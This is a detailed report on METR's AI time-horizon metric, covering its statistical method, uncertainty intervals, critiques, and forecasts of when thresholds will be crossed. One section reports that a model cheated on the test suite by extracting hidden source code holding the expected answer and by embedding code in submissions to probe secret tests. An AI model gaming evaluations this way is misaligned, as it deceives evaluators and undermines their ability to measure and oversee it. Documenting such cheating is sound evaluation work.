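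## Comparison with human working time: the time horizon and its interval

ADeLe's scale for amount of work reflects how long a task would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the time horizon, bases its measure on this property alone. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It is not how long the model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they solve.

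### From human times to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program can mark. To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. Researchers estimate the length of tasks without a successful human attempt.

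Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The formula resembles the two-parameter item response model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. However, the difficulty comes from human working time instead of the models' answers, and the slope varies by model instead of by item.

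METR uses the h and β that make the model's results most probable. Because tasks in the same family resemble one another, METR divides each result's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

If we set P to some success rate p and solve for t, we get the horizon at that rate:

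p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% this is simply h, and at 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it is about 1 hour if the slope is 0.56 and 2.1 hours if the slope is 0.8:

| Human time for the task | Success rate, slope 0.56 | Success rate, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 88% |
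| 2.1 hours | 73% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 32% | 25% |

A success rate of 50% could mean that a model solves half the tasks every time, or every task half the time. METR reports results between these two extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The bootstrap and the end of the task suite

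METR calculates the 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, and refits the curve to the resulting sample. Drawing families first allows for the possibility that a different suite would have contained different kinds of task.

The intervals have become much wider for the strongest models:

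| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's January 2026 table, before the March correction. Lee (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little to set an upper limit. The fit needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it well, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. If a resample omits the few families of long tasks that a model fails, the curve stays high and crosses 50% far beyond the length of the longest task.

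An experiment with a different set of tasks shows how much such missing failures can matter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks the model can do without written reasoning. The available tests were too short, and the fit gave 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary tests of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

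METR gives only a minimum for Mythos Preview because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. The upper limit of 55 hours is longer than any task the model attempted, so it depends on the logistic curve still holding at that length. The interval also overlaps almost entirely with that of Opus 4.6. This does not mean the two models are equally good, since both faced the same tasks and a paired comparison would be more precise. One of the original paper's main authors makes the same point about comparisons in a reply to critics on METR's website, but sees little reason to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The same author does not know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

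### METR's sensitivity analysis

The bootstrap accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but it treats the shape of the curve and the human times as fixed. In March 2026, METR tested how much other reasonable analytical choices would change the results, focusing on Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time.

The analysis came after the mistake behind METR's March correction was discovered. The software had included regularization, a penalty on β² that pulled every slope towards zero and so made the curves too flat. Suppose the data clearly show that a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. A curve with a slope of 0.8 then crosses 50% at 5.7 hours, and one with a slope of 0.56 crosses it at 11.9 hours. Flattening therefore lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model, whose results come mostly from tasks shorter than its horizon, so the correction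 lowered recent models' values. Flattening shortens the horizons of weak models.

The logistic curve itself has a similar effect. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. One failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 2.3 if it gives 90%, so these failures flatten the fitted curve. METR demonstrated the problem by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

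METR therefore tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, another used a curve that approaches 100% more slowly, and some assumed no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare these methods, METR left out one task family at a time, refitted each model's curve without it, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. Giving each model its own slope apparently adds more noise than information. METR's published percentages imply a shared slope of about 0.84 and, with that slope, a time horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12. Several other methods, including the standard one, predicted almost as well, and no test on this suite can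 show which curve is right beyond 30 hours.

Task selection had a larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Removing these tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but reduced Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that the model is just very good at this kind of optimization problem. If so, its skill at a handful of similar tasks added almost five hours to the horizon.

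The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping all lengths at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

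METR also used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds, and extends that relationship backwards to zero noise:

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already present, and k measures how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 removes the existing noise. For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45, so the corrected horizon is e^(−0.45), or 64%, of 12 hours. This is a rough estimate, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

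These are the results for Opus 4.6 (some calculated from METR's percentages):

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours | 1.0 hours |

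All the 50% horizons lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. However, every change in the table lowers the 50% horizon, so the 12-hour figure is probably too high. The interval's upper limit of 66 hours gives the misleading impression that a large error is more likely to be an underestimate.

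### Few long tasks, and few measured times

*How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the 1-to-2-hour tasks, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved none of the 2-to-4-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

METR had already acknowledged the shortage, and in January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was almost unchanged at 60 minutes, but GPT-5's rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, to just below its old interval. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The old and new suites share many tasks, so a completely new suite could have changed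 the estimates more.

Adding more tasks would not by itself correct a curve of the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and instead fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's. A reply on METR's website agrees that a flexible curve would be preferable, but says that the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

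METR has since extended its task suite again, in an update published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), also a second-hand account, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models complete tasks that take people about a working week. Measuring the length of such tasks directly would take people weeks, so adding longer tasks tends to worsen the shortage of measured human times.

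Even in January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. METR replies to critics that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizable errors in the human times barely affect the growth rate. But it also cites a concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if the researchers' estimates for long tasks are consistently too long or too short.

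Another objection is that METR counts only successful human attempts. If one person finishes a task in 4 hours and two others give up after 8, METR records 4 hours. The reply defends this choice by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but concedes that including failures would lengthen the measured times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that including them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%, which would offset part of the reduction from noisy task lengths. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The blog post is pseudonymous and AI wrote most of its code, but the code is public and the findings agree with METR's view that the growth rate is more reliable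 than any single horizon.

Critics also question METR's choice of participants and tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the human sample small and biased and the tasks contrived, since they involve no other people and mistakes are rarely penalized. METR accepts much of this. It compares its participants to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already familiar with a project, and warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do 8 hours of an employee's normal work.

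Company data suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The horizons he extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap depends on whose working time defines the horizon. Naam cites an estimate that specialists may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, which would still leave a factor of 3 or 4. His horizons are also extrapolated, not measured, so the comparison is better evidence against applying METR's figures directly to office work than against the figures themselves.

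### What 80% success should mean

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model, so there are two ways to define an 80% horizon. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a Bayesian item response model, calls them typical and marginal. The typical horizon is the length at which the model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model solves 80% of tasks of that length.

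Suppose half the tasks of any length are as hard for AI as ordinary tasks ten times as long, and the other half are as easy as ordinary tasks a tenth as long. A model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 2 when we account for these differences. Its typical 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/2), or 6 hours. Its marginal 80% horizon is only about 1 hour, because at that length it solves almost all the easy tasks but only about 60% of the hard ones. The 50% horizon is 12 hours under both definitions.

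The reanalysis argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because they are typical horizons. In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition because it fits the curve to results from both easy and hard tasks at a given length. In the example, those results would show 80% success at about 1 hour, not 6. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR calculates typical horizons, but doubts that its figures are truly marginal, since METR doesn't explicitly average over differences in difficulty.

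The estimates still differ. For a model that Kwa takes to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gives a marginal 80% horizon of about 5 minutes and a typical one of about 110 minutes, while METR's figure is 42 minutes. Barry's own Bayesian model also uses the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models are about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that the reanalysis counts errors in researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, because it treats estimated and measured human times alike. His model calculates horizons only from tasks with measured times.

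*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* itself cautions that human times need proper modeling, which would require individual times missing from METR's public data. Barry's explanation is plausible, so a tenfold error is unlikely, but the 80% horizon remains much less certain than METR's single figure suggests. METR's reply to critics says the 80% figure was originally an afterthought. Because each curve has only two parameters, better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

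Some uses would require success rates of 98% or more. According to an estimate in the same reply, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### When a model cheats

How evaluators treat cheating can change an estimate more than any of these statistical choices. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

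METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The range is so large because several of the attempts were on long tasks, which have the most influence on a strong model's horizon. Counting these attempts as successes removes failures that would have limited the estimate. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

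None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The bootstrap can't account for this uncertainty because it treats the scoring rule as fixed. The interval of 5 to 40 hours therefore excludes both of the other estimates.

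METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks.

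## Scores over time: regression and the date at which a threshold is reached

When METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably, it relied partly on the long-term trend. Forecasters also use trends to estimate when scores will reach a threshold, by fitting a regression line to scores and release dates and extending it. The estimated date depends on the line's current level, its slope, and whether the trend is linear.

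### From a fitted line to a date

If a measure follows the line a + bt, where t is time and b is the growth per year, it reaches a threshold s at

t = (s − a) / b

A measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, follows a straight line once we take its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, each unit is one doubling, and the formula becomes

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)

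An error in the estimated current level shifts the forecast date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. If the current horizon is really half the estimate, the threshold is reached one doubling time later than forecast. The effect of an error in the slope grows with the distance to the threshold. If the estimated doubling time is 10% too short, a one-year forecast is about five weeks too early and a ten-year forecast is about a year too early.

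A line fitted to the invented coding scores of models A to D rises by 18 percentage points a year and reaches 90% in January 2027. All four scores lie within 4 percentage points of the line, but four scores are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.5 to 25.5 points a year. Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios like the crossing formula, includes every date at which the confidence interval around the line contains 90%, which here gives a range from March 2026 to November 2028. The range extends 10 months before the central date and 22 months after it, because lowering the slope by a given amount delays the crossing more than raising it by the same amount advances it.

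That interval assumes a straight line. A logistic curve fitted to the same four scores reaches 90% in July 2027, six months later than the line. The line reaches 95% in April 2027, and the curve in June 2028.

### A worked case: one month of human work

Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, which is one month of a 2,000-hour working year. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

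Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.38 doublings, and 3.38 × 4.3 is 14.5 months. Combining the most favorable limits, and then the least favorable, gives the extremes:

| Case | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to crossing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 16 hours | 4.3 months | 3.38 | 14.5 months | Late May 2027 |
| Earliest | 55 hours | 3.7 months | 1.60 | 6 months | September 2026 |
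| Latest | 8.5 hours | 5.1 months | 4.30 | 22 months | January 2028 |

The range of 6 to 22 months puts the errors in level and slope at their limits together, so it is not a 95% interval. If the errors are independent, that combination is unlikely, and the range is too wide for these two errors alone. Combining their contributions as we would standard errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 7 to 19 months. But the calculation also assumes steady exponential growth, treats METR's minimum of 16 hours as a best estimate, and leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend. Once we allow for those, even 6 to 22 months could be too narrow.

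Raising the level from 16 hours to 55 brings the date forward by almost 8 months, while shortening the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.7 brings it forward by only 2. The definition of the threshold can matter more than either. If "a month" means 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours, the crossing comes 2.1 doublings, or 9 months, later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would also delay it. In METR's standard analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, and a tenfold gap takes 14 months to close at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

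### The effect of the start date

METR's January 2026 estimates give very different doubling times depending on where the trend begins. METR reports 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. If we start from 16 hours in March 2026 each time, the dates are:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
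| 2019 | 196.5 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | Late May 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

A later start date makes the trend more relevant to how models are built now, but leaves fewer models to estimate it from. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The doubling times for the other two start dates both fall outside that interval, so the choice of start date adds uncertainty that the interval does not include.

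The long trend also combines estimates from two task suites, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old estimates instead. Where METR could compare the suites directly, the change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. This happened because older models had shorter horizons on the new suite than on the old one, while newer models had longer horizons.

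Forecasters have to use judgment to weigh these trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast of the longest horizon at the end of that year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. The 131-day trend would have put the central forecast at about 40 hours, and the 89-day trend at more than 100. Within weeks, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

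### Did progress speed up in 2024?

If growth really became faster in 2024, the older data should count for less. Researchers test this by fitting a line with a bend:

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c afterwards. The software tries many values of τ and keeps the one that fits best. This search is a problem for ordinary significance tests, which assume that the researcher fixed τ beforehand. Because of random scatter, a line with a bend somewhere nearly always fits better than a straight line.

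Ho and colleagues applied this method to the leading models on their capability scale. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This was just short of the doubling they had required to count a change as an acceleration. In simulated histories where progress never sped up, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, a positive result would therefore raise the odds of one by a factor of only 2.6 (1/0.38). They recommend using the method as a warning signal in combination with other evidence.

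The size of the change does agree with METR's. The formula that converts capability into a time horizon gives doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months for the two slopes, compared with METR's 6.5 months since 2019 and 2.9 months since 2024. The two results are not independent, because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons and both trends rely on many of the same models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. If 5 points equal one doubling of the horizon, 15 points a year is a doubling every four months.

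Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several measures separately and found a speed-up in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these fields, a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without external tools, but the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length). The test could easily have missed a change. The evidence for an acceleration is much stronger in programming and mathematics than across AI capabilities in general.

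Part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may also come from measuring ability in human working time. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a steady gain in ability would raise a model's horizon quickly through this range. Leading models crossed most of it between GPT-4o, at about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 60. This cannot explain the whole change, because Ho and colleagues' index, which does not use human working times, also accelerates in 2024.

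Newer evidence from one company points to a second speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's own version of the ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons began growing faster by the same factor, the 14.5 months in the worked case would shrink to less than 8. But Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which does not move the frontier. Outsiders also cannot check the broader conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

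### The Rosetta Stone forecast

Ho and colleagues extend a single straight line for their main forecast. At their growth rate of 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67), capability reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, three years after they wrote. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

The printed formula gives a different result:

e^(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58) = e^11.66 ≈ 115,000 minutes ≈ 1,920 hours

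That is 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. A horizon of 17 weeks would require a capability of 4.51 with calendar weeks or 4.12 with working weeks. Neither rounds to 4.4, though calendar weeks come closer. The caption of their forecast chart gives a gain of 1.8 units, which would put the capability at 4.45 and the horizon at 14 calendar weeks. Rounding therefore explains only part of the gap between 11 and 17 weeks.

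The interval is also hard to reproduce. Given the slope's interval, the capability after three years could be 0.30 units lower or 0.36 higher, which would divide the horizon by 3.0 or multiply it by 3.8. A horizon of 17 weeks would then range from about 6 to 64 weeks, so the published upper limit of 30 weeks looks too low.

Ho and colleagues make a similar slip with the doubling time, which they give as around 5 months in the main text. In a footnote, they correctly calculate that horizons grow 7.6-fold each year, which is a doubling every 4.1 months.

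These discrepancies affect a crossing date less than they affect a horizon, because the horizon grows by a factor of 1.5 in only about two and a half months. A working month of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of 3.74. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65 in August 2025, the line reaches this level in August 2027. The limits of the slope interval give dates of spring 2027 and January 2028.

### Four curves with the same past

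The Bayesian reanalysis, from February 2026, tested how much the dates depend on the shape of the curve. It fitted the tasks, the models and the trend together, using four curves for the growth of ability: a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can accelerate or slow down; and an S-curve, which levels off.

All four fit the past about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differ by at most about 6 points, on a scale where the uncertainty is too large for this to identify a winner. But they give very different dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a threshold the reanalysis takes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of fully automated coding:

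| Curve | One month | 95% credible interval | 125 years | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| S-curve | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

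The straight line's date for one month, September 2028, is more than a year later than the date in the worked case, although both use a doubling time of 4.3 months. Most of the difference comes from the length of the month. The reanalysis does not state how many hours it counts as a month, but its table almost certainly uses 730 calendar hours rather than 167 working hours. September 2028 is 7.8 doublings after November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. If a month were 167 hours, the line would have been at only 44 minutes in November 2025, far below the 5.3 hours METR measured for that model. With 730 hours, it would have been at 3.2 hours, which is reasonable for a trend that runs below the record. For a working month, the straight line gives December 2027.

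The remaining gap of about six months comes from the starting point. In March 2026, the reanalysis's trend line was at about 5.8 hours, while Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more. The worked case starts from a record-breaking model and assumes that later models will stay as far above the line, whereas the reanalysis assumes they will return to it. If Mythos Preview was an early sign of faster growth, both dates are too late.

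Simple arithmetic shows why the curves disagree more about distant thresholds. Start again from 16 hours and a doubling time of 4.3 months, and let each doubling take 10% less or 10% more time than the last:

| Each doubling takes | Working month (3.4 doublings) | 125 calendar years (16 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13 months | 35 months |
| The same time | 14.5 months | 69 months |
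| 10% more time than the last | 16 months | 156 months |

The shape of the curve matters more than anything else for the more distant threshold, but less than uncertainty about the current level for the nearer one. In the first row, an infinite number of doublings would take only 43 months. The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed the prior assumption about that date.

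METR defends the exponential because it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is not evidence against one. Thomas Kwa of METR commented that data going back to 2019 would probably favor the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the reanalysis was then repeated with all of METR's models, the curves still fitted about equally well, although no smooth curve closely followed the bend in the trend.

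Each credible interval in the table assumes that its curve is correct. A forecaster who considers the straight line and the quadratic equally likely should combine them. The combined range for reaching 125 years is roughly late 2028 to mid-2033, which is wider than either interval alone. The S-curve almost never reaches the threshold, so if a forecaster also includes it and gives it more than about a 2.5% chance, the 95% interval has no upper limit.

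Requiring a higher success rate changes the dates but not the shape of the trend. The straight line reaches a horizon of one calendar month at 80% success in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one. This 20-month delay is about what we would expect from the 4.5-doubling gap between the reanalysis's two 80% horizons, and errors in the human times may exaggerate it.

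### Trends in separate domains

All these dates apply to METR's software tasks or to a broad index. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks to see whether other domains follow the same trend. It estimated how long each task takes people, often without direct measurements, and fitted a logistic curve that allows for lucky guesses.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
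|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months | 7–20 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months | About 5.5 years |

Computer use had a much shorter horizon but a similar slope, so METR describes it as about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each. Self-driving has a different slope, so the gap between it and the other domains keeps growing. A single date for when "AI" reaches a threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one of these domains.

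Some domains have no usable horizon. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so video length was a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR recommends reporting plain scores in such cases.

The growth rates in the table are less certain than they look. Many leaderboards publish only a model's overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For these leaderboards, METR assumed that the odds of failure multiply by 1.8 with each doubling of task length, as they do on METR's own tasks. Under this assumption, a model that solves 90% of tasks that take people 30 minutes has a horizon of 6.3 hours. If the odds of failure instead multiply by 3.3, its horizon is only 1.8 hours. METR found an error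 of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, where the approximate method overestimated both the horizon of a strong model and the growth rate.

METR also warns that benchmark designers may choose domains in which they expect progress soon, and that benchmark tasks are easier to train on than real work. Later evidence partly supports this. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower ability on these tasks, but one round of tests cannot show how fast that ability is changing.

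The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. Newer models exceeded its earlier trend, so a forecaster who had extended that trend would have expected their abilities later than they arrived. Forecasters need results from several more models to tell whether growth has become faster or the level has jumped once, and the two imply very different dates for distant thresholds.

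The trend can also depend on whether models are allowed to reason in writing, as they normally are when *task horizons* are measured. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured performance without this written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), on 43 benchmarks. Without CoT, the 50% horizon of leading models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and is about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5. At that rate, it would take almost 12 years to reach 167 hours.

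Company data show that a domain can even have different trends at different success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. A logistic curve through the two groups gives these horizons:

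| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it is far shorter than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because success rates rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that progress on real research is dramatically slower than the forecasts implied. The same data give less support for that conclusion at 50% success. However, the curve is based on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons are well below the length of the shortest tasks in either group.

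### Why the published intervals are too narrow

METR's bootstrap for the doubling time resamples tasks but not models, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty due to which models companies happened to release and when.

Ordinary regression does allow for scatter among models, but it assumes that the deviations from the line are independent. They usually aren't, because developers build each model on the methods and data of earlier ones. A model far above the line tends to have successors above it too. If successive deviations have a correlation of ρ, the slope's standard error grows by a factor of roughly

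√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.7, so an interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year calculated assuming independence would widen to about 0.38 to 0.76.

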